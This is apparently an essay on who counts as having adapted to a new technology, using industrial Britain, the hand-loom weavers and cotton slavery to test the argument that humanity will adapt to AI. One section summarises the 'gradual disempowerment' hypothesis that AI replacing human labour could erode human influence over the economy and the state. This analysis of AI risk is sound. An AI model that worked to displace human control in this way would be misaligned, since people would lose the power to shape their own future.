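# Nation, class or species: who counts as having adapted to a new technology

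## What it means to say that someone adapted to a technology

People adapt to a technology when they change their work, skills, laws and habits after a new machine or method changes their circumstances. Historians and economists have studied adaptation in many settings, from cotton weaving in industrial Britain to telephone exchanges in twentieth-century America. People now cite this history in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), usually as reassurance that humanity will cope with AI because it has coped with every earlier technology.

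Whether history shows that people adapted to a technology depends on whom one counts. When power looms spread through the British cotton industry, the country grew richer while the earnings of hand-loom weavers collapsed. The *unit* of adaptation is the person, group, nation or species whose fate one uses to judge whether adaptation succeeded. People who cite the historical record seldom say which unit they are using.

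### The argument from past adaptation

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Many earlier technologies upset the lives of the people they reached.
2. Each time, we adapted.
3. We have also become better at adapting, so a faster change need not overwhelm us.
4. Advanced AI belongs with those earlier technologies.
5. So we will probably adapt to advanced AI.

Most people who use the argument don't defend the third premise. Jason Crawford does, in an essay for The Roots of Progress, *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?* He starts with the writer Alvin Toffler, who coined the term "future shock" in the 1960s for the disorientation people feel when change overtakes them too quickly. Crawford agrees that change keeps speeding up, but argues that it need not outrun us because adaptation speeds up too.

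His evidence is a set of paired cases. Match factories began using white phosphorus in 1830. It rotted workers' jaws, but governments did not widely ban it until 1912. Radium paint, used on glowing dials from about 1914, did similar damage, and he estimates that manufacturers stopped using it within 56 years at most. Potato blight in the 1840s killed a million people in Ireland and drove another million abroad, and he asks whether any developed country has since suffered a comparable loss. He attributes the trend to scientists now detecting trouble early, as they did with the thinning ozone layer, and to societies having far greater means of responding, from instant news to flexible factories.

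Crawford says that his examples came off the top of his head, that he may have fallen for confirmation bias, and that nothing guarantees the trend will continue. He does not take the last two steps of the argument above, though other people do.

The word "we" is a problem because it refers to different people from one of his cases to the next. With the matches, "we" means governments, which reacted so slowly that their ban could not have helped anyone who dipped matches in 1830. With the blight, it means the population of an island, so a family that emigrated and prospered counts as a loss. When he compares job-hunting through newspaper advertisements with signing up for gig work on an app, the unit is one unemployed person, and adapting means finding some work, whether or not it is as good as the old work. Toffler's own prediction was about the minds of individuals, "most human beings alive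 today", so the speed at which governments and firms get rid of a dangerous paint is hardly relevant to it.

Crawford's trend may still be real, but the longer argument works only if "we" means the same thing throughout. If "we" means the people whom each technology hit hardest, the claim that we adapted each time is false for many of them. If it means the human species, the claim is true, but it could hardly be false, since nobody would be here to make it if the species had failed to adapt. On that reading, the argument shows only that humanity will still exist after advanced AI, in some condition. The premises don't support taking "we will adapt" as a promise about one's own life or the lives of one's children.

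"Adapted" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a group survived, that it grew richer, or that it kept its *standing*, meaning its power to shape its own future.

### Gradual disempowerment

The fourth premise places AI in a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI does not belong in that class. The paper hypothesizes that humans could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, even without a machine revolt or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

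On this account, markets and governments serve human wants, however imperfectly, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. This second kind of influence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI removes the need for people, deliberate steering weakens too, since a strike has little force when the employer has another source of labour. AI systems would also follow existing bad incentives more efficiently than people do. Losses of influence in one domain would spread to others, because money can buy policies that bring in more money. Eventually, humans would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

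On this account, earlier machines posed no such threat because each took over a narrow task. The calculator did the arithmetic, but people still decided which sums were worth doing. AI might become a *general substitute*, a technology that can replace workers in nearly all tasks, which would leave them no neighbouring task to move into. Kulveit and colleagues point out that wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People earn by producing and then direct production by spending, so if AI did the producing, they would lose the wages that let them direct it.

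They distinguish two degrees of loss. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, for instance because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy, perhaps from shares or state payments, but still lose influence. Growth figures would be high, while a growing share of economic activity would have nothing to do with what people wanted. They compare the cultural effect to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose artists have better tools and a wider reach than before but whose cultures are marginal within the states around them.

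The case for the hypothesis rests on reasoning about incentives, supported by analogies. The best of these is probably the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes and so can take less notice of its citizens. But even a rentier state needs human police and clerks, so it shows a weaker version of the effect. An obvious objection to the hypothesis is that governments could tax AI profits and share them out. Proponents answer that this moves the problem to the state, which gains leverage over citizens who live on its payments and no longer fund it. That is plausible, but it assumes that votes and laws count for little once the state no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, which not everyone will accept.

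Relative disempowerment matters most for the argument from past adaptation. If people's incomes can rise while their standing falls, even a long record of rising incomes is weak evidence about their standing.

### A town with a hundred earners

An invented example makes the difference between units easier to see. A town has a hundred earners. Ten are weavers who earn 20 shillings a week, and the other ninety earn 10 shillings a week in various jobs. Then a mill owner brings in power looms.

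| | Number | Before | After | Change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers | 10 | 20s | 5s | −150s |
| Everyone else | 90 | 10s | 13s | +270s |
| Average of the town | 100 | 11s | 12.2s | +120s |

The *adopter* is whoever takes up a technology and directs its use, in this case the mill owner. The *displaced party* is whoever did the work that the technology now does, in this case the weavers. Most of the ninety are neither. They had no say over the looms and happen to live in a town where looms are profitable.

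The town's average income has risen by about 11 per cent. Nine earners in ten have gained, while the weavers have lost three-quarters of their income. The weavers don't take the 13-shilling jobs because they have a poor *outside option*, the best living a displaced party can get by doing something else. A fifty-year-old weaver with one skill and bad eyesight may be offered no more than 4 shillings for other work, so he goes on weaving for 5. A displaced worker is much worse off if the best offer falls below the *upkeep threshold*, the least a worker must produce to cover the cost of keeping it, as happened to most of the draft horses that engines replaced.

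Economists have a standard way to judge whether the town gained, and its history explains why it is odd. By the 1930s, many economists had given up on adding one person's satisfaction to another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the attempt to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. But almost every reform hurts somebody, so economists could recommend very little without some way to weigh gains against losses.

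The solution was the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks both published in 1939. A change passes if the winners could repay the losers in full and still come out ahead. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, recounts Kaldor's example, the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on grain. The repeal harmed landowners and helped everyone who bought bread.

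The town passes the test because the winners gain 270 shillings a week and the losers lose 150. A levy of 1 shilling and 8 pence on each of the ninety would put every weaver back on 20 shillings and leave the ninety with 11 shillings and 4 pence each, still more than they started with. If the town collected it, everybody would end up at least as well off as before, which economists call a Pareto improvement. But the test requires only that such a levy be possible. Kaldor called it "a political question" whether anyone should actually pay it. The town therefore passes by the same margin even if it collects no levy and ten households live on 5 shillings a week.

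"The gains outweighed the losses" is a statement about a sum, but people use it as though it settled more. The paper *Harming Irreparably* criticises the use of this test, whether gains outweigh losses, to defend financial liberalisation, which leading economists recommended knowing it would hurt many people.

The test also has a technical weakness. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that when a change brings more of one good and less of another, the test can approve the change and then approve reversing it. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law says that adding up gains and losses in money is reliable if there is only one good or if relative prices don't change, and otherwise only under rather special assumptions about people's tastes. A new technology usually does change relative prices, as the power loom did by making cloth cheaper. The comparison of 270 against 150 holds because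 the example assumes that prices stay the same.

### When only the children recover

Thirty years later, the ten weavers have died or stopped work. Each had one child, who took up another trade at 13 shillings. The average wage is now 13 shillings and nobody in town earns 5, so the old dispute over the loom appears to have ended well.

Whether the weavers recovered depends on whom we count. *Incumbents* are people already in an occupation when the machine arrives, and *entrants* are people who come of working age afterwards. The incumbent weavers never recovered. The entrants had nothing to recover from, because they never earned a weaver's wage. The wages of weaving families fell from 20 shillings to 5 and then rose to 13, which is a partial recovery at best. The occupation no longer exists. The town's wage records show a fall and a rebound, but no single person there lived through both.

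A weaver on 5 shillings does not get his living back when his son earns 13. One can object that this is too strict, since parents care what becomes of their children and the weaver might take real comfort from his son's wage. But that comfort cannot support an argument that depends on the weaver having recovered his own living.

Economists have documented this pattern in detail in a recent case, though the shock came from trade rather than a machine. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) linked US census and employer records to follow workers and local labour markets from 2000 to 2019, as Chinese imports undercut American manufacturing. Places more exposed to the imports permanently lost factory jobs relative to less exposed places. After 2010 they more than replaced them with service jobs, many in low-paying industries such as retail and hospitality. Workers who were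 in manufacturing at the start did not, on average, recover. They were more likely to leave employment or take lower-paid work, and less likely to move to another area.

Autor and colleagues attribute the rebound in jobs almost entirely to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, and very little of it to factory workers changing sector. The former factory workers stayed and aged in place. These places had more jobs than before but a lower share of their people in work, because the jobless had not left. Whether a place counts as having recovered therefore depends on which figure is used.

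### How climate researchers handle the same problem

People who study adaptation to climate change met this difficulty early, because so many measures that protect one group harm another. In *Successful adaptation to climate change across scales*, Adger, Arnell and Tompkins (2005) argue that an action may succeed for one person, organisation or level of government and fail for another. One of their examples is a flood embankment, which keeps one town dry but often makes floods worse downstream. Another is the air-conditioning that people in western Europe rushed to install after hot summers. It cools the people who buy it but uses energy that adds to warming, so the harm occurs later as well as elsewhere.

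They therefore judge an adaptation by four criteria, and meeting its own goal, or effectiveness, is only one of them. Efficiency weighs benefits against costs, including those with no market price. Equity covers both who gains or loses and who gets to decide. Legitimacy is whether the people affected, including those who took no part in the decision, accept it.

The invented town scores unevenly on this list. The looms were effective for the mill owner, and they look efficient, with a surplus of 120 shillings a week. The result is poor on equity unless the town collects the levy. Legitimacy depends on whether anyone consulted the weavers, which the wage table doesn't show.

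Adger and colleagues give no formula for weighing these criteria against each other. The weights differ between countries and change over time, and planners who assume rapid global growth tend to give priority to the aggregate and leave out losses among marginal groups. Adger and colleagues also think the level at which a society chooses to tackle an environmental problem reflects the interests and power of whoever defined the problem. It seems fair to suspect the same when someone judges how a technology turned out by a nation's average income.

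The parallel is limited because a heat wave is a hazard from outside, whereas a weaver has to adapt to a machine that someone else chose to install. The power loom is therefore more like an air conditioner than a flood, since in both cases one party's successful adaptation becomes part of what everyone else must adapt to.

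## Britain as a nation, 1760 to 1870

People who say that society came through an earlier technological upheaval usually have industrial Britain in mind. Britain mechanised first, and by 1870 it was far richer and more populous than in 1760, and more of its people could vote. It is therefore the most likely case to support using the nation as the unit of adaptation.

Great Britain had about 8 million people in 1760 and 26 million in 1871. In earlier centuries, that much growth would have driven wages down, because many more people would have had to live off the same land. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race between Population and Technology*, modelled how population and wages affected each other in England from 1570 to 1850. They estimate that the population could grow by only 0.4 per cent a year before 1760 without lowering real wages (wages adjusted for prices), and by 1.5 per cent a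 year afterwards. A population takes about 170 years to double at the first rate and less than 50 at the second. Even keeping wages flat was therefore an achievement while the population was growing this fast.

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that the average real wage rose by 123 per cent between 1840 and 1900. He estimates Britain's output at £310 million in 1830 and £650 million in 1860, in 1850s prices. English life expectancy at birth rose from the mid-thirties in the 1760s to about 41 by 1871.

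The vote matters because it affects people's standing as well as their comfort. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that fewer than one adult man in ten could vote before 1832. The Reform Act of that year admitted many middle-class householders, and the Act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate, mostly by admitting working men in the towns. Parliament also created factory inspectors in 1833 to enforce limits on child labour in textile mills. No single family or trade could have done this for itself, which is a good reason to take the nation seriously as a unit.

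Even so, the vote did not widen for everyone. The 1832 Act expressly limited its new franchise to men. In Preston, a cotton town, nearly every resident man could vote before the Act. Existing voters kept the right, but younger men had to meet a new property qualification, so the electorate shrank as the older men died.

### Engels' pause

Most of the rise in wages came late. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the delay after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book *The Condition of the Working Class in England* described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor.

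| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

From 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions had finally become common enough to affect the whole economy, output per worker rose by about a fifth but the average wage did not rise.

Allen calculates output per worker by dividing estimates of national output by the number of people at work. The estimates, by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, exist only for a few benchmark years, so he interpolates the years between. For wages, he takes Charles Feinstein's series of manual workers' earnings, divides it by the cost of living, and adds 14 per cent to cover salaried and self-employed people too. He then multiplies the wage by the number of workers to get the total that went to labour.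 He calculates landowners' rents in a similar way and counts the rest of national output as profit.

By Allen's estimates, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. The share going to profits more than doubled, from 20 per cent to over 40. Because Allen calculates profit as a remainder, his profit figures will be too high if Feinstein's wage figures are too low, and vice versa.

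Allen explains the pause with a model of the whole economy. The new technology needed a great deal of capital for mills and machines, and for the houses and streets of growing towns. Employers could not easily make up for a shortage of capital by hiring more workers, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so a larger share for profits meant more investment. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. When Allen reran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared, since Britain no longer had to house and equip so many extra workers.

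If he is right, the pause helped to fund the later rise. He writes that wages keeping up with productivity "was not a viable option", because income had to shift towards property owners before investment could grow. The nation's success would then include a large transfer from the workers of 1820 to those of 1880, without the earlier workers' consent.

Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that the pause was inevitable. They blame machines that replaced workers without creating enough new tasks for them, and laws that kept workers from voting or bargaining collectively. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, while voting rights and trade unions expanded. On their account, different laws could have shortened the pause.

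Allen's model can't settle the disagreement, because it sets wages by what an extra worker adds to output and leaves out bargaining. It does get the timing of the upturn in wages right. Allen fitted it to the growth of total output, but he used figures for how income was divided only for 1770 and 1860. However, workers gained political power in roughly the same decades as capital caught up, so the timing fits both explanations. Other historians put more weight on war, bad harvests and grain tariffs, which Allen thinks were incidental.

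### The dispute over wages

Some dispute that wages lagged so badly. Acemoglu and Johnson compare rival estimates of the rise in real wages from 1770 to 1833, which range from 8 to 40 per cent.

The lowest figures use the wage measure of Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, which takes agricultural wages and adjusts for changes in each county's population. It gives a rise of 8 per cent with Allen's price index and 13 per cent with one by the economic historian Gregory Clark. Feinstein's series gives 21 per cent and Clark's own gives 40. (Feinstein's 21 per cent is compatible with the 12 per cent quoted earlier because the start and end years differ, and real wages jumped about with the price of food.)

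Feinstein and Clark largely agree about workers' money wages but disagree about what those wages would buy, particularly after 1815. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 51 per cent according to Clark, but by 21 per cent according to Feinstein and 25 per cent according to Allen. Much of the argument has been about bread. Clark's original index gave bread and flour 18.5 per cent of a working family's budget, while Feinstein gave them about 30 per cent. Clark's figure drew partly on a political pamphlet of 1734 that Allen considers unreliable.

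Allen tested the budgets by working out how much wheat each implied the country ate. Clark's implied much less than the available supply and Feinstein's more, so Allen settled on a weight of 28.5 per cent. Clark has since adopted a similar weight but kept most of his price series, including the one for bread, which Allen also disputes.

Allen's growth rates imply that output per worker rose by roughly 35 per cent between 1770 and 1833. If Clark's wage figure is right, wages kept pace with output per worker over the period as a whole. Clark also argues that output grew more slowly than Crafts and Harley thought, which would mean that workers gained the most from industrialisation. Allen replies that his model still shows a pause, though a milder one, when he uses Clark's wages.

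Allen's price index looks like the better one, since he checked it against something other than prices. But the case for a pause in real wage growth doesn't depend entirely on his index. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that real wages rose little or not at all until well into the 1810s even on Clark's figures, and until the middle or late 1820s on the others.

A national average can also stay flat while some people gain and others lose. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda reject the idea that living standards stagnated, because they find that real wages rose sharply in the industrialising north and fell in the previously prosperous south. A farm labourer in the south got poorer while the national average wage edged up.

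### Heights and deaths in the towns

Real wages do not measure the conditions people had to live in to earn them. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and Leeds and Bradford more than doubled in the thirty years to 1831. Sewers and clean water did not keep up. Acemoglu and Johnson cite parts of Manchester where 33 privies served 7,095 people, about 215 per privy, and report that death rates in the textile towns rose from the 1820s.

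In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death among labourers and their families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. This exaggerates the difference, because a town with many young families has many infants, and infants died in large numbers everywhere. Life expectancy at birth avoids this problem. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney's *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998) estimates that life expectancy at birth in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s.

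National life expectancy barely improved between the 1820s and the 1860s, partly because so many people were moving from healthier villages into these towns. Some of the higher pay in the industrial north therefore compensated workers for shorter lives, but all of it appears as a gain in a wage series.

Historians also use height, because children who are badly fed or often ill tend to grow into shorter adults. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory studied military recruits and found that average height rose at first, then fell among men born towards the middle of the nineteenth century. John Komlos, using similar records, thinks the decline began in the eighteenth century.

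The height evidence may be biased because British soldiers were volunteers. If civilian jobs improved, taller and healthier men would have had less reason to enlist, so the average recruit could have become shorter even if the average Briton did not. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz made this objection in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (2017). The evidence on deaths is stronger because it doesn't depend on who chose to enlist, although burial records in the towns were patchy before national registration began in 1837.

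### A nation outlives its members

A man born in 1785 might have started work at 15. When he was 45, the average real wage was no higher than when he began. He would have been past 50 by the time wages were rising steadily, and 86 at the census of 1871. Hardly anyone who was an adult in 1800 lived to be counted in that census, by which time the nation was prosperous. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an estimate by Joel Mokyr and two co-authors that wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect higher productivity.

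Like the invented town, the nation can recover when its members don't, because new workers replace the old. People who died or emigrated also drop out of the national average. The average wage for 1870 doesn't include a child who died of cholera in Leeds in 1832 or a labourer who gave up and sailed for Canada, so the hundred-year line on the chart rises without showing their losses.

The later gains were still real, and the people of 1870 matter as much as those born earlier. The national figures are a roughly accurate guide to whether Britain would be a good country for the great-grandchildren of someone living in 1760, but not to that person's own working life, or to that of someone who was 20 in 1800.

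### Britain among other nations

Even if the nation is the right unit, Britain is only one nation, and people remember it because it industrialized first and did well. A better test would follow many countries through the same technologies.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, compared the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries over two centuries. They noticed that curves of a technology's use over time, such as the number of telephone lines relative to national income, have much the same shape in different countries. A curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if the country used it less once it had arrived. The horizontal distance gives the *adoption lag*, the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and the vertical distance gives the *intensity of use*.

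The average lag was 42 years. Non-Western countries used the technologies about 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones (Comin and Mestieri count Japan as Western). Over time, new inventions reached poor countries after shorter delays, but the gap in how much countries used them widened.

Average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri reproduced about three-quarters of this widening with a growth model that used the observed lags in technology adoption and intensities of use. Late arrival explains a good part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low use explains it in the twentieth.

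The method assumes that every country follows a curve of the same shape, set using mainly American, British and French data. The paper also does not address why some countries used the technologies less, so its results don't show whether poor countries failed to adapt or whether something else, including colonial rule, hindered them.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a recent update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates that the spinning spindles invented in 1779 took an average of 117 years to reach the 25 countries with usable estimates. A typical country in that group therefore began using them in the 1890s, when Britain had been selling machine-spun cotton abroad for a century.

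Fink and colleagues do find that poorer countries have caught up in the use of mobile networks invented since 1990. But they measure use generously, by counting everyone who lives within range of a signal.

Britain is therefore a poor guide to how nations in general fare. It adopted the new technology and for decades sold its products to countries that had not, including India, whose spinners and weavers had to compete with Lancashire. A wider sample does not show that most nations failed, because incomes can rise in both rich and poor countries even as the gap between them grows. By 2000, people in most poor countries had higher incomes than their ancestors in 1820, so it could still be true that nations usually get richer in the end. The claim that they usually keep their standing would be harder to defend, because a country with a seventh of its rivals' income has much less influence over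 trade, loans and war.

### The people who grew the cotton

A national boundary also determines whose losses are counted. Allen's figures cover Great Britain but not Ireland, which was part of the same state from 1801. They therefore leave out the million people who died in the Irish famine of the 1840s.

The people who grew Lancashire's cotton are further outside the nation. British imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds by weight a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Enslaved people in the American South grew much of it. Eli Whitney's 1793 *cotton gin*, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton fibre, made it profitable to grow the crop across a vast inland area. The American harvest rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821.

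Acemoglu and Johnson take the harvest figures from a standard history of the British cotton industry by S. D. Chapman, who credits the increase to the gin and to how readily American planters responded to demand. They note that Chapman, like several other historians of the period, does not mention slavery there. An account of Britain's success can easily leave slavery out, because raw cotton enters such an account only as an import that arrives at Liverpool at a certain price.

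The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 0.7 million in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. This was about 2.5 per cent a year, almost twice the rate of Britain's population in the nineteenth century. Little of the growth came from new arrivals, because Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808. If population growth were the only measure, as it might be for a species, enslaved Americans did better than the British.

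Population figures can show that a group survived, but they are not evidence that it had power over its own future. Enslaved people in the United States had about the lowest standing that people can have. They could not vote, leave, keep what they earned or stop an owner from selling their children. Slaveholders moved roughly a million of them from the older states to the new cotton lands, breaking up families.

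The gin took over one task, removing the seeds, and made planting and picking more valuable, so these workers were still needed. Employers usually have to pay free workers more when their work becomes more valuable. Because these workers were enslaved, their purchase price rose instead, and their owners kept the gain.

This complicates the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that people keep much of their influence because economies can't run without them. When the American Civil War cut off the cotton supply in the early 1860s, mills across Lancashire stopped work, which showed that the industry had needed the enslaved people who grew the cotton. Yet their labour had given them hardly any influence over the industry, because slaveholders could use violence to make them work.

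## The hand-loom weavers

A national average also doesn't show what happened to each trade. Hand-loom weavers made cotton cloth at home, mostly in Lancashire, on looms they worked by hand and foot. In 1806 they earned twice as much as people in the cotton factories. By 1820 they earned a fifth less, and their pay was still falling.

### The boom

The weavers had good years because machines sped up spinning, the step that turns raw fibre into yarn for weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's mule, a spinning machine, cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but nobody had a workable machine for weaving it, so hand-loom weavers had more work.

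Merchants delivered yarn to the weavers' cottages, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. The trade was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so thousands of people took it up, including some who had lost their work as spinners. The number of weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. By some accounts, a weaver could earn 40 shillings in a four-day week in the best years.

Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, checked such accounts by estimating a weaver's pay as the price of a standard cotton cloth minus the yarn and the merchant's costs. Around 1770, weavers and building labourers earned about the same. From the late 1790s, weavers earned more for some twenty years, and at the height of this "golden age" they earned two or three times as much as labourers.

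### Why a slow machine paid

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, built a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on the project without making a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. His loom managed 35 picks (passes of the shuttle across the loom) a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65, allowing for stops to mend broken threads.

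Mill owners could still make money from the power loom because they ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women to mind it for less than a hand weaver earned. They also had a new dressing machine, which stiffened the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went on the loom. This saved so much time that one weaver with an assistant could mind two looms.

Even so, Allen argues, the slow loom would have lost money if hand weavers had earned less. He modelled a mill of 100 looms at the average prices of 1800 to 1814, when investors expected a return of 10 to 15 per cent. The mill reached that return at 36 to 38 picks a minute, very close to the actual speed of Horrocks's loom. He then modelled the same mill as if the boom had never happened and weavers had earned only a labourer's wage. A piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279, and a loom would have needed 64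 picks a minute to be profitable, a speed that Allen says looms reached in 1822. In his view, the weavers' prosperity made a poor machine worth using, which gave mills a reason to improve it. He thinks that without the golden age, perhaps nobody would ever have invented the power loom.

Allen finds support in the linen industry of Ulster. Cotton power looms could weave linen with minor changes, yet in the 1840s Irish weavers still worked by hand because their labour was so cheap. After the famine, wages rose and the power loom spread. This is good evidence that wages affect whether firms buy an existing machine, but weaker evidence that they affect invention. Cartwright spent much of his money on the power loom in the late 1780s, when, by Allen's own estimates, weavers earned about as much as labourers. High pay seems to explain the timing of the power loom's success better than it explains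 why anyone tried to build one.

### The collapse

The statistician George Wood compiled the best-known figures in 1910. They are in old pence, with 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Weaver's weekly earnings | Workers in cotton factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 126,000 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 75d | 187,000 |

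A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured the loss by working out how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy, and averaging the four. The average was 281 pounds for 1797–1804 and 103 pounds for 1818–1825. Near the Lancashire town of Colne, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833. After rent and loom repairs, the 1833 income left 7 shillings and 9 pence for food, clothes and everything else.

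Weavers were badly exposed to falling cloth prices because they received what was left after the merchant covered his costs. In Allen's model, yarn accounts for about 189 of the 279 pence that a piece of cloth sold for. A good weaver finished about two pieces a week. If the price fell by 30 pence, or 11 per cent, and yarn cost the same, he lost about 5 shillings a week.

The power loom can't explain the whole fall, however. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820. Even if each did the work of two hand weavers, they made only about a tenth of the cloth. Rates for weaving muslin at Bolton were already falling after 1800, before Horrocks had his patent. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early decline. High pay attracted newcomers to a trade that was easy to enter, and the number of weavers rose by another 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 while earnings were dropping. Soldiers returning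 from the Napoleonic Wars also needed work.

The power loom then made a recovery impossible. The economic historian David Landes, drawing on a contemporary account, wrote that by the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a cottage weaver. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

### What the headcount missed

Wood puts the number of weavers at 240,000 for every year he lists from 1820 to 1831, probably carrying one estimate forward rather than using a series of counts. More than 200,000 remained in 1833. His figures show no unemployment between 1820 and 1831, although earnings fell by a quarter over those years.

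Payment by the piece made this possible. A mill owner who lost orders had to dismiss people or run at a loss, but a merchant could cut the rate or send out less yarn. In the slump of 1826, a quarter of Bolton's 6,000 weavers had no work and another quarter had half work, but all of them were still weavers. Those with work worked longer hours to make up for lower rates. By the 1830s, people generally believed that weavers worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. If so, their extra cloth may have pushed the price down further.

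The numbers did eventually fall, to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. By then the cotton factories employed 452,000 people.

### Why they stayed

Landes attributed the slow exit to the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. The historian E. P. Thompson was more sympathetic but also thought independence mattered. Weavers had chosen their own hours, worked alongside their families, and talked or sang at the loom, but one who entered a mill became a servant, or a "hand".

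Duncan Bythell, who wrote a history of the hand-loom weavers, stressed the lack of other work. He argued that few people left the trade until factory employment grew rapidly from the 1820s. Acemoglu and Johnson mostly agree. Lancashire had no other booming industry, and spinning was already mechanized. Returning to farm work was probably difficult, partly because landowners had enclosed much of the common land.

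The employment figures support Bythell for the early years. Cotton factories added 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820. Even if every new job had gone to a hand weaver, the factories could have taken only about one in seven of the weavers of 1820. Landes has a better case for the years that followed, since factories added another 82,000 workers by 1833 while the number of weavers fell by only 27,000.

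But mill jobs were not open to everyone. Mill owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Women minding power looms earned about 11 shillings a week in 1818, more than the average hand weaver earned two years later. A fifty-year-old hand weaver therefore had poor alternatives to his trade even when his daughter could find good work at the mill. A household could adapt by sending its children to the mill while the father stayed at his loom.

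Members of Parliament argued over this point in June 1834. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, someone had claimed that the weavers' distress was nearly over, partly because they now found other work for their children. A supporter of the weavers called such statements "utterly fallacious".

Weavers who did move into the mills often gained income but lost standing. They had been more like small independent producers than employees, and people spoke of them as selling cloth rather than labour. In the mill, the owner set the hours and the pace. Contemporary sources describe an agreement among factory owners not to hire anyone who had quit another employer nearby, which would have weakened a worker's main threat, to quit.

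### What petitioning achieved

Weavers sought help from Parliament for decades, though hardly any of them could vote. In 1808 they asked for a legal minimum wage, and some employers agreed. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, quotes a witness who said that the smaller manufacturers in his town had generally petitioned for it. Parliament refused. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them weavers, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Troops broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

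In April 1826, crowds in Lancashire attacked 21 mills in three days and destroyed more than 1,000 power looms. Soldiers shot six people dead. Some manufacturers then agreed to pay weavers a standard rate, which they admitted was a starvation wage, but competitors who paid less undercut them. The manufacturers who had agreed to the rate asked the government to make it compulsory. William Huskisson, the minister responsible for trade, called the idea "a vain and hazardous attempt" to interfere between workers and employers.

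The weavers had more success in getting Parliament to listen. In May 1834, Hansard records, John Maxwell asked the Commons for an inquiry and said that 500,000 hand-loom weavers were in distress, a figure that must have included people who wove other fibres. The Commons appointed a select committee, and in 1835 John Fielden, an MP who owned cotton mills, backed a minimum-wage bill. It had no chance against members who opposed any regulation of wages. When the weavers' allies tried again in 1837, one member was willing to let them introduce a bill so that its sponsor might "be convinced of its impracticability", according to Hansard's *Hand Loom Weavers*. That December, Fielden presented a petition based on visits to 876 weaving families in Manchester. It stated, Hansard reports, that 3,274 people lived on the earnings of 1,740 looms.

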